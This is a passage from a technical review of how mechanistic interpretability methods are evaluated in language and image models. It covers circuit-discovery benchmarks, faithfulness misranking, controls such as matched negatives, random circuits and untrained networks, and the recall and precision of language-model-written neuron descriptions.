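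Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Circuits with at least half of the edges make up half of the range, while circuits with up to 2% of the edges, the size that Hanna and colleagues aim for, make up only 2% of it. A method could get a CMD of 0.03 even if its circuits with less than 3% of the edges (about 970 edges in GPT-2 small) recovered nothing, as long as its larger circuits matched the model. The benchmark's random circuits have a CPR of 0.25 to 0.32 and a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75, close to the predictions in the last row of the table.

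CMD also compares averages, so even a value near 0 doesn't rule out the loss of the model's errors seen on indirect object identification.

### How the methods rank

The first two results columns below cover indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The last column covers a different model with a built-in circuit.

| Method | CPR | CMD | ROC area, built-in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 2.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
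| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean ablation in the search | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Exact patching replaces the value on each edge in turn and measures the change, which EAP only estimates. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the original and the altered prompt. One version does this for the model's inputs, and the other for the model's internal values. The learned mask is a choice of edges trained to keep the output distribution close to the model's. Information flow routes look for edges where the first node's output resembles the second node's input, without using ablation.

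Exact patching and the learned mask are almost tied on CMD, but exact patching has more than twice the CPR. Mueller and colleagues select different circuits for the two scores, keeping the edges that help most for CPR and those with the largest effect in either direction for CMD. Exact patching's CPR of 2.30 and CMD of 0.02 therefore come from different sets of circuits.

Mueller and colleagues judge the inputs version of EAP-IG the best on average by both scores across all the models and tasks. Rankings vary between models. Exact patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen-2.5 its CMD is 0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG. The researchers suggest they may have run exact patching, which is slow, on too few examples.

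Later gains on the benchmark have been mostly in CPR. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the edge scores of several methods. On the benchmark's private test set, average CPR rose from 1.59 to 1.83, while CMD stayed at 0.03. The circuits behind the CPR score already outperformed the model and now do so by more, though the paper describes this as more precise circuit identification. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues also chose settings that minimised CMD minus CPR, which favoured this outcome because CMD was already close to 0 and nearly all the possible improvement was in CPR.

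### Models with built-in circuits

Researchers can build a model around a circuit they choose, instead of relying on hand-found circuits. Conmy and colleagues used two tiny transformers made with Tracr, a program that turns code into a transformer's weights. One reverses a list and the other computes the proportion of items that are an "x". Their circuits have only 15 and 10 edges, respectively.

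With zero ablation, ACDC perfectly recovered the circuits in both compiled models, one for reversing lists and one for computing proportions. When it replaced activations with values from other inputs instead, the area under its ROC curve was only 0.20 for reversing lists and 0.68 for proportions. On indirect object identification, zero ablation lowered the area from 0.87 to 0.54. The ablation that works best on a compiled model is therefore a poor guide to which one will work best on an ordinary language model.

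Resample ablation also misses Tracr components that respond only to a word's position, for the same reason it misses the constant bias in the toy model. Conmy and colleagues could recover these components only by scrambling the position information in the replacement inputs.

Mueller and colleagues trained a somewhat larger model, with six layers of four heads each, to follow a simplified version of the circuit for indirect object identification, using the approach of InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. The last column of the earlier table gives the results. Exact patching, which had the best CPR and CMD on GPT-2 small, does worse than random here. EAP with mean ablation, which did poorly on GPT-2 small, comes second.

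Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure of exact patching. It used few examples, and it tests each edge alone, although running a circuit means removing many edges together. But EAP also scores edges one at a time and reaches 0.73, so testing edges alone doesn't fully explain the failure.

The model changed along with the measure, so the reversal doesn't prove that CPR and CMD are poor guides to the right circuit. The best way to check would be to compute CPR and CMD on the model with the built-in circuit as well. Random edge scores got an ROC area of 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths between methods may be chance. The benchmark gives only the ROC area for this model, so we can't tell how many of the edges in a small circuit would be wrong.

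### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues tested whether a faithfulness score can be used to pick the better of two circuits. They used four tasks with circuits that had been found by hand and ten InterpBench models with built-in circuits. They made candidates by removing some of a known circuit's components at random and adding the same number from outside it, so every candidate was as large as the original. The swaps ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit.

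Each candidate got two scores. The faithfulness score was the average KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's on one set of prompts, where lower is better. The held-out score was the share of new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the model under resample ablation, except for year comparison, where it was the share of valid endings. A pair of candidates is misranked if the circuit with better faithfulness has the lower held-out score, and the loss is the difference between the two held-out scores.

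The table covers pairs of edited candidates. The percentages follow from the counts in the paper.

| Known circuits | Ablation in the faithfulness score | Pairs misranked | Median loss, in points | Pairs misranked with a loss of at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found | Resample | 5.7% | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Hand-found | Mean | 15.5% | 3.0 | 5.9% |
| Hand-found | Zero | 32.1% | 14.1 | 21.0% |
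| Built-in | Resample | 3.1% | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| Built-in | Mean | 6.0% | 1.5 | 2.2% |
| Built-in | Zero | 33.2% | 13.7 | 23.2% |

With resample ablation, faithfulness usually ranks the better circuit higher, and when it doesn't, the loss is mostly small. Many of these misrankings may not be real. The held-out test used 100 prompts with three replacements each, so on tasks with one answer per prompt, one answer out of 300 changes the score by 0.33 points. At least a quarter of the misrankings on hand-found circuits involved a loss no larger than that, and a different sample of prompts could easily reverse such small differences.

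With zero ablation, faithfulness misranks about a third of the pairs, and the circuit it ranks higher is often much worse. In one InterpBench model, it ranked the edited circuit above the built-in one in 72% of comparisons, and in those comparisons the edited circuit's held-out score was 61 points lower on average. Changing the formula doesn't solve the problem. With resample ablation, scores based on the margin or the probability of the right answer misranked slightly more pairs than KL divergence did.

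Misranking also occurs among circuits from automated searches. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a learned-mask method 30 times each on every task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. On the four tasks with hand-found circuits, faithfulness under resample ablation misranked from 13.2% of pairs (learned mask) to 24.4% (EAP-IG). The average loss was only one or two points. Under mean ablation, the rate for EAP-IG rose to 46.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

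These rates are higher than those for the edited circuits, perhaps because repeated runs of one method produce circuits of similar quality, which are harder to rank. Some edited circuits for indirect object identification were nearly intact, while others were so damaged that they agreed with the model only about half the time, so many pairs were easy to rank.

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Components in the circuit receive replaced signals from outside it, and one circuit may perform better than another with these signals without being closer to the model's mechanism. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original outside signals for both circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking on both the prompts used in the search and new ones. However, they tried up to 50 restorations per pair,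 so it would help to know how often the same procedure reverses a correct ranking.

### Limits of the held-out score

The held-out score always uses resample ablation, so the high misranking rates under zero ablation show that the two kinds of ablation rank circuits differently. Blaming zero ablation for the difference requires the study's assumption that resample ablation is the better guide to the model's behaviour.

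Agreement with the model's answers is also a weak sign of a shared mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. On one InterpBench task, the built-in circuit agrees with the model on 97.8% of answers, while circuits from the four search methods average between 98.5% and 100%. Many of these circuits therefore get a higher held-out score than the built-in circuit. If faithfulness ranks the built-in circuit higher, Geng and colleagues count that as a misranking.

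The hand-found circuit for Docstring agrees with the model on only 34% of prompts. On indirect object identification, a circuit can agree with the model on about 99% of prompts while reproducing none of its errors. Each circuit also appears in many pairs, so the thousands of misrankings are far from independent.

The edited candidates would allow a more direct test, because the number of wrong edges in each is known. A candidate with 20% of its edges swapped has a sensitivity and a precision of 80%. One could check how often faithfulness favours the candidate with more wrong edges, without using any ablation to decide which is better. The built-in circuits suit this test best, but even they have no single agreed list of edges. To make one run correctly in their edge-based test, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing edge of its components, which expanded it from 30 edges to 587.

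## Other tasks, matched negatives and random circuits as controls

For most tasks there is no known circuit to compare with, so researchers need other ways to catch a bad explanation. One is to give a proposed circuit a test that it should fail. An addition circuit shouldn't matter much for science questions, and a circuit for identifying crocodiles shouldn't identify a teapot as one. Another is to test something that can't be the right explanation, such as a random part of the network or an untrained network, and check that it scores worse than the proposed circuit.

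The literature uses "specificity" for several of these checks. In one sense, it is the share of pictures without a crocodile that a crocodile circuit correctly rejects, so a circuit that outputs "crocodile" for every picture has a specificity of 0%. That circuit may still have perfect task specificity, which means that ablating it leaves every other class unharmed. The full network rejects most teapots but has no task specificity, because ablating it harms every class. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, uses "specificity" in a third sense, for a check that random subgraphs of the same size do worse than the circuit.

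### Ablating another task's circuit

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured task specificity in five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components kept for at least half of its prompts.

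They then set each circuit to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on its own task and on the other tasks. As a control, they ablated the same number of heads and MLP blocks, chosen at random from outside the circuit. They repeated both tests with single MLP neurons as the units, and with two search methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

In the table, coverage is the median share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost compared with the random control, as a share of the model's original accuracy. The last column is the damage that a task's own circuit does to the task, minus the average damage that the other five tasks' circuits do to it.

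| Units | Search | Coverage | Necessity | Own damage minus others' damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points |

The component circuits from EAP-IG pass the necessity test easily, but ablating another task's circuit does almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits are far more task-specific, but they contain less than 5% of what the search finds for a typical prompt. Mean ablation gave similar results.

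The component circuits for different tasks overlap heavily. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks share, on average, 56% of the components that appear in either circuit. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task share only 23%, so switching the search method changes a circuit more than switching the task.

On average, a task's circuit in Llama 3.2 3B shares 26 to 34 components with another task's circuit and has 22 to 33 that the other lacks. Two random sets of this size, drawn from the model's 700 components, would share about five. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a circuit shares 20 or 21 components with another task's circuit and has only two or three that the other lacks. This overlap is almost unavoidable because the circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. The model has 26 of these, and any two sets of 23 share at least 20.

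Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, and ablated each part separately. For this test they kept only components that the search had selected for every prompt. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating an exclusive part usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the task it came from. On addition, ablating the exclusive part removed 95% of the model's accuracy, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

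This test may understate task specificity because each split compares only two tasks. A component in the easy-science circuit but not the addition circuit may also be in the hard-science circuit, so worse performance on the hard questions is to be expected.

### How shared components pass both standard tests

A small invented model shows how a general-purpose part of a network can look like the circuit for one task. The model computes a + s × b, where a and b are the first and second numbers and s is +1 for addition and −1 for subtraction. One component reads a, another reads b, and a third reads the operation and outputs s.

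A researcher who studies addition can test the two number readers as a circuit, taking the replacement values from other addition prompts. On all of these s is +1, so replacing it changes nothing, and the circuit gets every sum right and passes the sufficiency test. It also passes the necessity test, because ablating the number readers makes the answer wrong. But the same two components also pass both tests for subtraction, even though they don't include the component that distinguishes the two tasks.

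A negative case reveals the omission. Given 7 − 2, with replacement values taken from addition prompts, the circuit outputs 9 instead of the model's 5.

Li and Subramani's searches also miss components that only signal "this is addition". Their altered version of an addition problem is another addition problem, so such a component doesn't change between the two prompts. Both methods multiply a component's change by an estimate of how much that change matters, so its score is zero. The choice of altered prompts may therefore explain some of the missing task specificity, but it can't explain all of it, because the neuron circuits came from the same prompts.

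### Running a circuit on another task's prompts

Researchers can also run a circuit alone on prompts from a second task. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) did this with predictions about gender. For each task, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that recovers at least 80% of the model's behaviour. One task relies on stereotypes, as when the model continues "The nurse identifies as" with "female". Another relies on pronouns, as in "She identifies as".

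In Llama 3.1 8B, the stereotype circuit had a faithfulness of 1.0 on the pronoun task. The pronoun task's own circuit probably scored lower, because it only had to reach 0.8 and a search for the smallest circuit tends to stop near its threshold. A high score on the pronoun task is therefore poor evidence that a circuit is specific to pronouns. Averaged over many pairs, circuits for predicting gender words recovered 77.2% of the behaviour on gender-word tasks and 72.9% on pronoun prediction.

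A circuit's low score on a second task is informative only if the circuit does well on its own task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for each circuit on several variants of its task. With 5% of the edges, 17 of 59 EAP circuits had faithfulness below 0.3 even on the variant they came from. If such a circuit also fails on other variants, it is just a bad circuit. All 69 EAP-IG circuits scored above 0.3 on their own variant, with a median of 0.90.

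The test must also be able to detect a difference when there is one. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, using words that were common or rare in the training text. The circuits for common and rare words had different edges, but a transfer test showed that edges found for one group also helped with the others. To check that this test could find real specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these models, and the transfer test detected the difference. In the original experiment, the test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

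### Matched negatives and off-target damage

A matched negative is the same as a positive case except for what should change the answer. For example, 7 − 2 is a matched negative for 7 + 2. *When Circuits Are Too Broad*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, includes matched negatives among its four "mechanistic unit tests" for a proposed circuit or feature.

- Harmless rewrites: the effect should survive a rewording that leaves the right answer unchanged.
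- Matched negatives: the effect should disappear on similar prompts where the behaviour shouldn't occur.
- Off-target damage: changing the circuit should leave other behaviours intact.
- Cheap baselines: the circuit should beat simple alternatives of the same size.

A circuit that always outputs "yes" passes on every harmless rewrite but fails on the matched negatives. Similarly, a supposed circuit for detecting praise might only detect the word "good". It would pass on any rewrite that keeps the word but fail on "The film was not good".

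The paper reports failures of this sort in a controlled case study and in a small pilot with distilgpt2, a compact version of GPT-2. Tests that used only target prompts missed errors involving particular words and negation. The pilot is too small to show how common such errors are.

When Veloso and Schütze ablated the neurons most relevant to gender stereotypes, the models became much worse at factual gender, such as following "the woman" with "she". Some of the same changes looked like improvements on prompts that test only for bias.

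Off-target damage depends on how strongly the researcher intervenes, for instance on whether they weaken a circuit's output or remove it. Suppose two circuits reduce accuracy by these invented amounts.

| Strength | Circuit P: target task | Circuit P: other tasks | Circuit Q: target task | Circuit Q: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 30 points | 3 points | 60 points | 30 points |
| Full | 60 points | 10 points | 90 points | 60 points |

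At full strength, Q has the larger effect on the target task. But when both have a target effect of 60 points, P lowers scores on the other tasks by 10 points and Q lowers them by 30. *When Circuits Are Too Broad* therefore plots target effect against off-target damage over a range of strengths. The paper calls this curve a specificity frontier, though it measures task specificity.

Circuit size has a similar effect. When Li and Subramani raised the share of neurons kept per prompt from 10% to 30%, the gap between own and off-target damage for EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

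### Strict tests and random circuits

Shi and colleagues turned several of these checks into statistical tests, three of them strict, and tried them on six published circuits. These were the two built into Tracr models, the hand-found circuits for indirect object identification, year comparison and Docstring, and an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

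- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should outscore the model about half the time. Shi and colleagues allowed 40% to 60%.
- Independence: after the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
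|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Year comparison | fail | fail | fail |

A pass means only that the test found no significant violation. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real violations. The minimality failures were substantial, since about half the edges in the year-comparison circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect object identification circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

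Used together, the equivalence and independence tests can catch some degenerate circuits even on positive cases alone. In the toy model with a bias b, a detector d and a suppressor n, suppose the detector's output varies evenly from +1.5 to +2.5 on pictures of the object, so the full model's total ranges from +0.5 to +1.5. Under zero ablation, {b} always totals +1, so it outscores the model on half the pictures and passes equivalence. But it fails independence, because the total of d and n, which it leaves out, still rises and falls with the model's total. {d} passes independence but fails equivalence, because it always outscores the model by 1. If the replacement values come from plain backgrounds instead, {d} matches the model on every positive case, and the components it leaves out are constant on those cases. It therefore passes both tests, although it accepts every lookalike.

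A more lenient test uses a sample of 100 random circuits to check whether the circuit is more faithful than 90% of random circuits. To pass at the usual 5% significance level, the circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. The circuits for indirect object identification and year comparison passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The Docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges.

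The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Conmy and colleagues' version of the indirect object identification circuit has 1,041 edges. A random circuit that lacks a tenth of the model's edges will lack about 104 of these on average, so it can do badly even though it contains most of the circuit it is compared with.

The result also depends on how researchers draw the random circuits. Khadka compared circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges, in a graph of about 32,000, with random subgraphs of the same size, which scored 0.00 on all seven new behaviours. If the edges are drawn from the whole graph, each has only a 1.5% to 3.7% chance of being included, so the subgraph will contain few if any complete routes from input to output. Almost any connected circuit would beat such a control. Shi and colleagues set a harder test by building their random circuits from complete paths.

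A circuit passes a similar test for necessity if ablating it does more damage than ablating a random circuit. All four hand-found circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but Docstring failed when the random circuits could include any edge. When the replacement values came from altered prompts, ablating the whole model did less damage on two tasks than ablating just the circuit, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit by ablation damage alone.

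### Later work on random controls

Researchers can also compare ablating a circuit with ablating the most damaging control set, rather than a typical one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how four models distinguish living from lifeless things. Ablating the "top-20" circuit cut accuracy to between 2% and 11%, whereas ablating the most damaging control sets left it above 80%. Few random sets would pass this test, but a part of the model that every task needs could.

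A comparison with random circuits is weaker when the sample is small. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports circuits that are more faithful than 80% of random circuits, based on ten repetitions. If that means ten random circuits, even beating all ten wouldn't show at the 5% significance level that a circuit beats more than 80% of them in general, because a circuit that beats exactly 80% would beat ten in a row 11% of the time.

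Comparing discovered circuits with random ones can give the opposite result when circuit sizes aren't matched. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits from 7,561 combinations of defensible analysis choices and counts how often two circuits support different claims. Across all sizes, 73% of pairs of discovered circuits supported different claims, compared with 68% of pairs of random circuits, so the discovered circuits looked less stable. But random circuits with more than 1,000 edges touch all 156 components and therefore all support the same claim. Among circuits of the same size, the rates were 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones.

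The direction of a difference matters too. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026), one proposed group of heads differed from random ablations by 5.6 standard deviations, but in the wrong direction. The group would have passed a test based only on whether the difference was significant.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out that the tests by Shi and colleagues evaluate one fixed circuit. They reran the search on 100 resampled datasets and found that small changes in the data can produce very different circuits. Resampling can expose a circuit that was found only because of a lucky sample, but not a bias that recurs in every search.

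### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, found some that appeared to respond. With a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 positive results.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability methods need a similar check. The researcher keeps the network's architecture, gives it random weights and runs the whole method again. After B such runs, the p-value is

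p = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 untrained networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%.

Méloux and colleagues used untrained networks as a control for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values. At every layer of BERT, a trained language model, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 untrained copies. An untrained network still passes on information about which words are present, and a probe can learn from that. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the untrained copies.

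Other methods do better. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for readable features in three language models. In the untrained versions of these models, none of 175 candidates reached the threshold in two of them, and 11 did in the third.

For circuits, the untrained control can show that a score is too easy to achieve. Suppose each of the toy model's three components has random weights and is equally likely to push every picture towards yes or towards no. In seven out of eight such networks, at least one component pushes towards yes, so a search can find a circuit with a perfect score on the positive cases. {b} therefore gets a p-value of about 0.88. The full model gets the same p-value because it also scores 100%. The control shows that the score is uninformative but doesn't identify the bad circuit.

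If the score also includes plain backgrounds, untrained components will rarely separate the two kinds of picture, so {d} should pass even though it accepts lookalikes. Méloux and colleagues themselves call the removal of dead-salmon results "a low bar". A trained network may contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce a behaviour, and explanations based on any of them could beat the untrained control.

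### Which degenerate circuits each control catches

The table applies the controls to the toy circuits and to the shared number readers from the arithmetic model.

| Control | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating other tasks' circuits | Shared components presented as one task's circuit | A constant bias that affects only one class |
| Harmless rewrites | Circuits that depend on one sentence template | Circuits that always give the same answer |
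| Matched negatives | Constant answers, missing inhibition and shared components, if the set includes the right negatives | Errors on kinds of negative that the set leaves out |
| Random circuits of the same size | Circuits no better than a random selection | Constant biases, missing inhibition and shared components, if they beat the random circuits |
| Equivalence and independence together | {b} and {d} under zero ablation | {d} when replacement values come from plain backgrounds |
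| Untrained networks | Scores that a search can reach without training | Trained circuits that do only part of the task |

### Shared components as part of the mechanism

Li and Subramani raise an objection to their own emphasis on task specificity, which is that networks may reuse general steps across tasks and that this could help them generalise. Li and Subramani cite a finding by Merullo and colleagues that, in GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for indirect object identification and a task about coloured objects share 78% of their attention heads. A shared component can therefore be part of the real mechanism for both tasks.

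Their case study of Llama 3.2 3B supports this in part. All six task circuits share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head gives about three quarters of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, so it seems to serve a general function. Another attends to digits in the addition task and to names in the indirect object identification task, so it may do related work in both. The study doesn't establish what the 14 MLP blocks do.

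Some of the sharing between tasks' circuits may come from the choice of units. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use different neurons in the same block. Circuits made of individual neurons barely overlap between unrelated tasks, which fits this explanation.

The objection is valid but limited. In the arithmetic model, both number readers take part in addition, so an explanation without them would be wrong. But an explanation with only the number readers doesn't show why the model adds instead of subtracting. Low task specificity is therefore no reason to remove a component from a circuit, but it is evidence against calling the circuit a mechanism for one particular task and against expecting its ablation to remove only that ability.

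## Descriptions of neurons: recall without precision and precision without recall

Researchers also explain networks one unit at a time, by giving each neuron or learned feature a short description of what it responds to, such as "pets" or "days of the week". Features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal values from a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. Features are usually easier to describe than neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, so language models write most of the descriptions.

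Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a description of it. Then, given only the description, it predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

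### Two directions of error

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a neuron that responds to pets. The example has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
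| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of pictures activating the neuron that also fit the description, and precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that also activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one.

"Animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall. "Picture" would too, which makes it the counterpart of a circuit that outputs "crocodile" for every photograph. "Dog" has perfect precision, although the neuron also responds to cats. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the other descriptions.

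These definitions treat the description as a prediction about the neuron, so the neuron's activation is the reference standard. If we instead measure how well the neuron detects pets, the true label is the reference standard, and recall and precision swap names.

| What the researcher measures | Name if the description predicts the neuron | Name if the neuron detects the concept | Low when the description is |
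|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activating inputs that show the concept | Recall | Precision | Too narrow |
| Share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron | Precision | Recall | Too broad |

Published papers use both conventions. Oikarinen and colleagues note that an early study of image networks reported what they call recall as precision. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a feature has low sensitivity if it does not activate on inputs that it should respond to. In the pets table, this lowers precision. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general "math" feature does not activate because a narrower "algebra" feature is active instead. Below, recall and precision mean the same as in the pets example.

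### Scoring the strongest activations

In perhaps the most common evaluation, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the description fits them. This measures only recall. It takes little work because raters don't have to look through the many inputs that don't activate the neuron, but they would need those inputs to see that a description is too broad.

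Bills and colleagues scored each neuron's description on ten texts, five with top activations and five drawn at random. OpenAI's announcement of the work reports descriptions for all 307,200 neurons, with over 1,000 descriptions scoring at least 0.8.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of these high-scoring descriptions. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each into a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the description.

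On average, the neurons did not activate on about a third of the examples that fit their descriptions (precision 0.64), and about half of their activations were on words that didn't fit (recall 0.50). The "days of the week" neuron, for instance, did not activate on "Thursday" but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Among these 300 neurons, the GPT-4 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This is limited evidence against the GPT-4 scores, because all 300 were between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak over such a narrow range. The low precision and recall are better evidence.

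Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description can score so well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "year 2000 and 2001". Precision is 50% if the two years are equally common in the test. The ten-text score can reveal the error only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share q of all texts does, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − q)⁵

When one text in a thousand contains "2001", the error goes unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

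### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues used the two errors in the pets example to test the scores themselves. A good score should fall when someone replaces a correct description with one that is too narrow or too broad, and their procedure simulates both changes.

1. Take a neuron with a known correct concept, and mark every input that shows the concept.
2. For the missing-labels test, delete each mark with a probability of one half. The marks now describe a concept that is too narrow.
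3. For the extra-labels test, start again from the correct marks and add new ones to random inputs until there are about twice as many. The marks now describe a concept that is too broad.
4. Recompute the score after each change, and check whether it has fallen by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Pass the metric if its score falls for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

The tests used real neurons from image classifiers and language models in eight settings, as well as simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. For 13 of the 18 metrics, the table gives the share of real neurons for which the score fell.

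| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict | Tends to overlook descriptions that are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fails | Too broad |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fails | Too broad |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95% | 59% | Fails | Too broad |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | Fails | Too broad |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fails | Too narrow |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | Fails | Too narrow |
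| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails | Either |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | Fails | Either |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% | Passes | Neither |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Passes | Neither |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | Passes | Neither |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes | Neither |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Passes | Neither |

Errors in real descriptions aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried real categories on one image classifier. They replaced the random additions with the next broader class in a dictionary hierarchy, and the random deletions with a narrower class. They call the results essentially identical. No metric crossed the 90% threshold, but some numbers changed a lot. Balanced accuracy fell for 65% of neurons when the extra labels came from a real broader class, but for none when they were random.

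Passing both tests doesn't make a metric reliable. Cosine similarity passes both, but it depends on a neuron's average activation. In another experiment, the researchers scored each metric on how well it ranks correct descriptions above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Adding 1 to every activation in a bird classifier cut cosine similarity's score from 0.90 to 0.04 and left every other metric's score unchanged. The added constant has no functional importance, since the next layer can cancel it.

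In this ranking experiment, correlation (0.88), cosine similarity (0.87) and the area under the precision-recall curve (0.84) had the highest average scores across several models. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation on top and random inputs scored 0.66. Precision scored 0.80, close to the F1 score's 0.81, even though precision fails the missing-labels test. It may have done well because most of the wrong descriptions were unrelated to the neuron rather than slightly too narrow, and precision can reject unrelated ones. Most of the neurons came from the output layer, where the right concept is known, so the ranking may differ for hidden neurons.

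### Rare concepts

Balanced accuracy corrects for base rates in the crocodile example, but here it barely penalizes a description that is too broad. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs show a concept and a neuron responds to exactly those. A description that fits those 100 inputs and 100 others has a precision of 50%. But the 100 false positives are only 0.1% of the 99,900 inputs without the concept, so balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995. A description that fits every input would still get a low score of 0.5.

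The next table shows how much each score falls for the simulated neurons when the extra-labels test doubles the number of marks.

| Share of inputs with the concept | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 score | Correlation, all inputs | Correlation, top and random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.029 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.0002 |

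The last column shows the same weakness as the "2001" example. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of the most strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones, so the score can fall only if at least one of the random inputs has an extra mark. For a concept found in 1% of inputs, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, and the score fell in 22.6% of simulation runs. For a concept found in 0.1% of inputs, the probability is 2.5%, and the score fell in 2.7% of runs.

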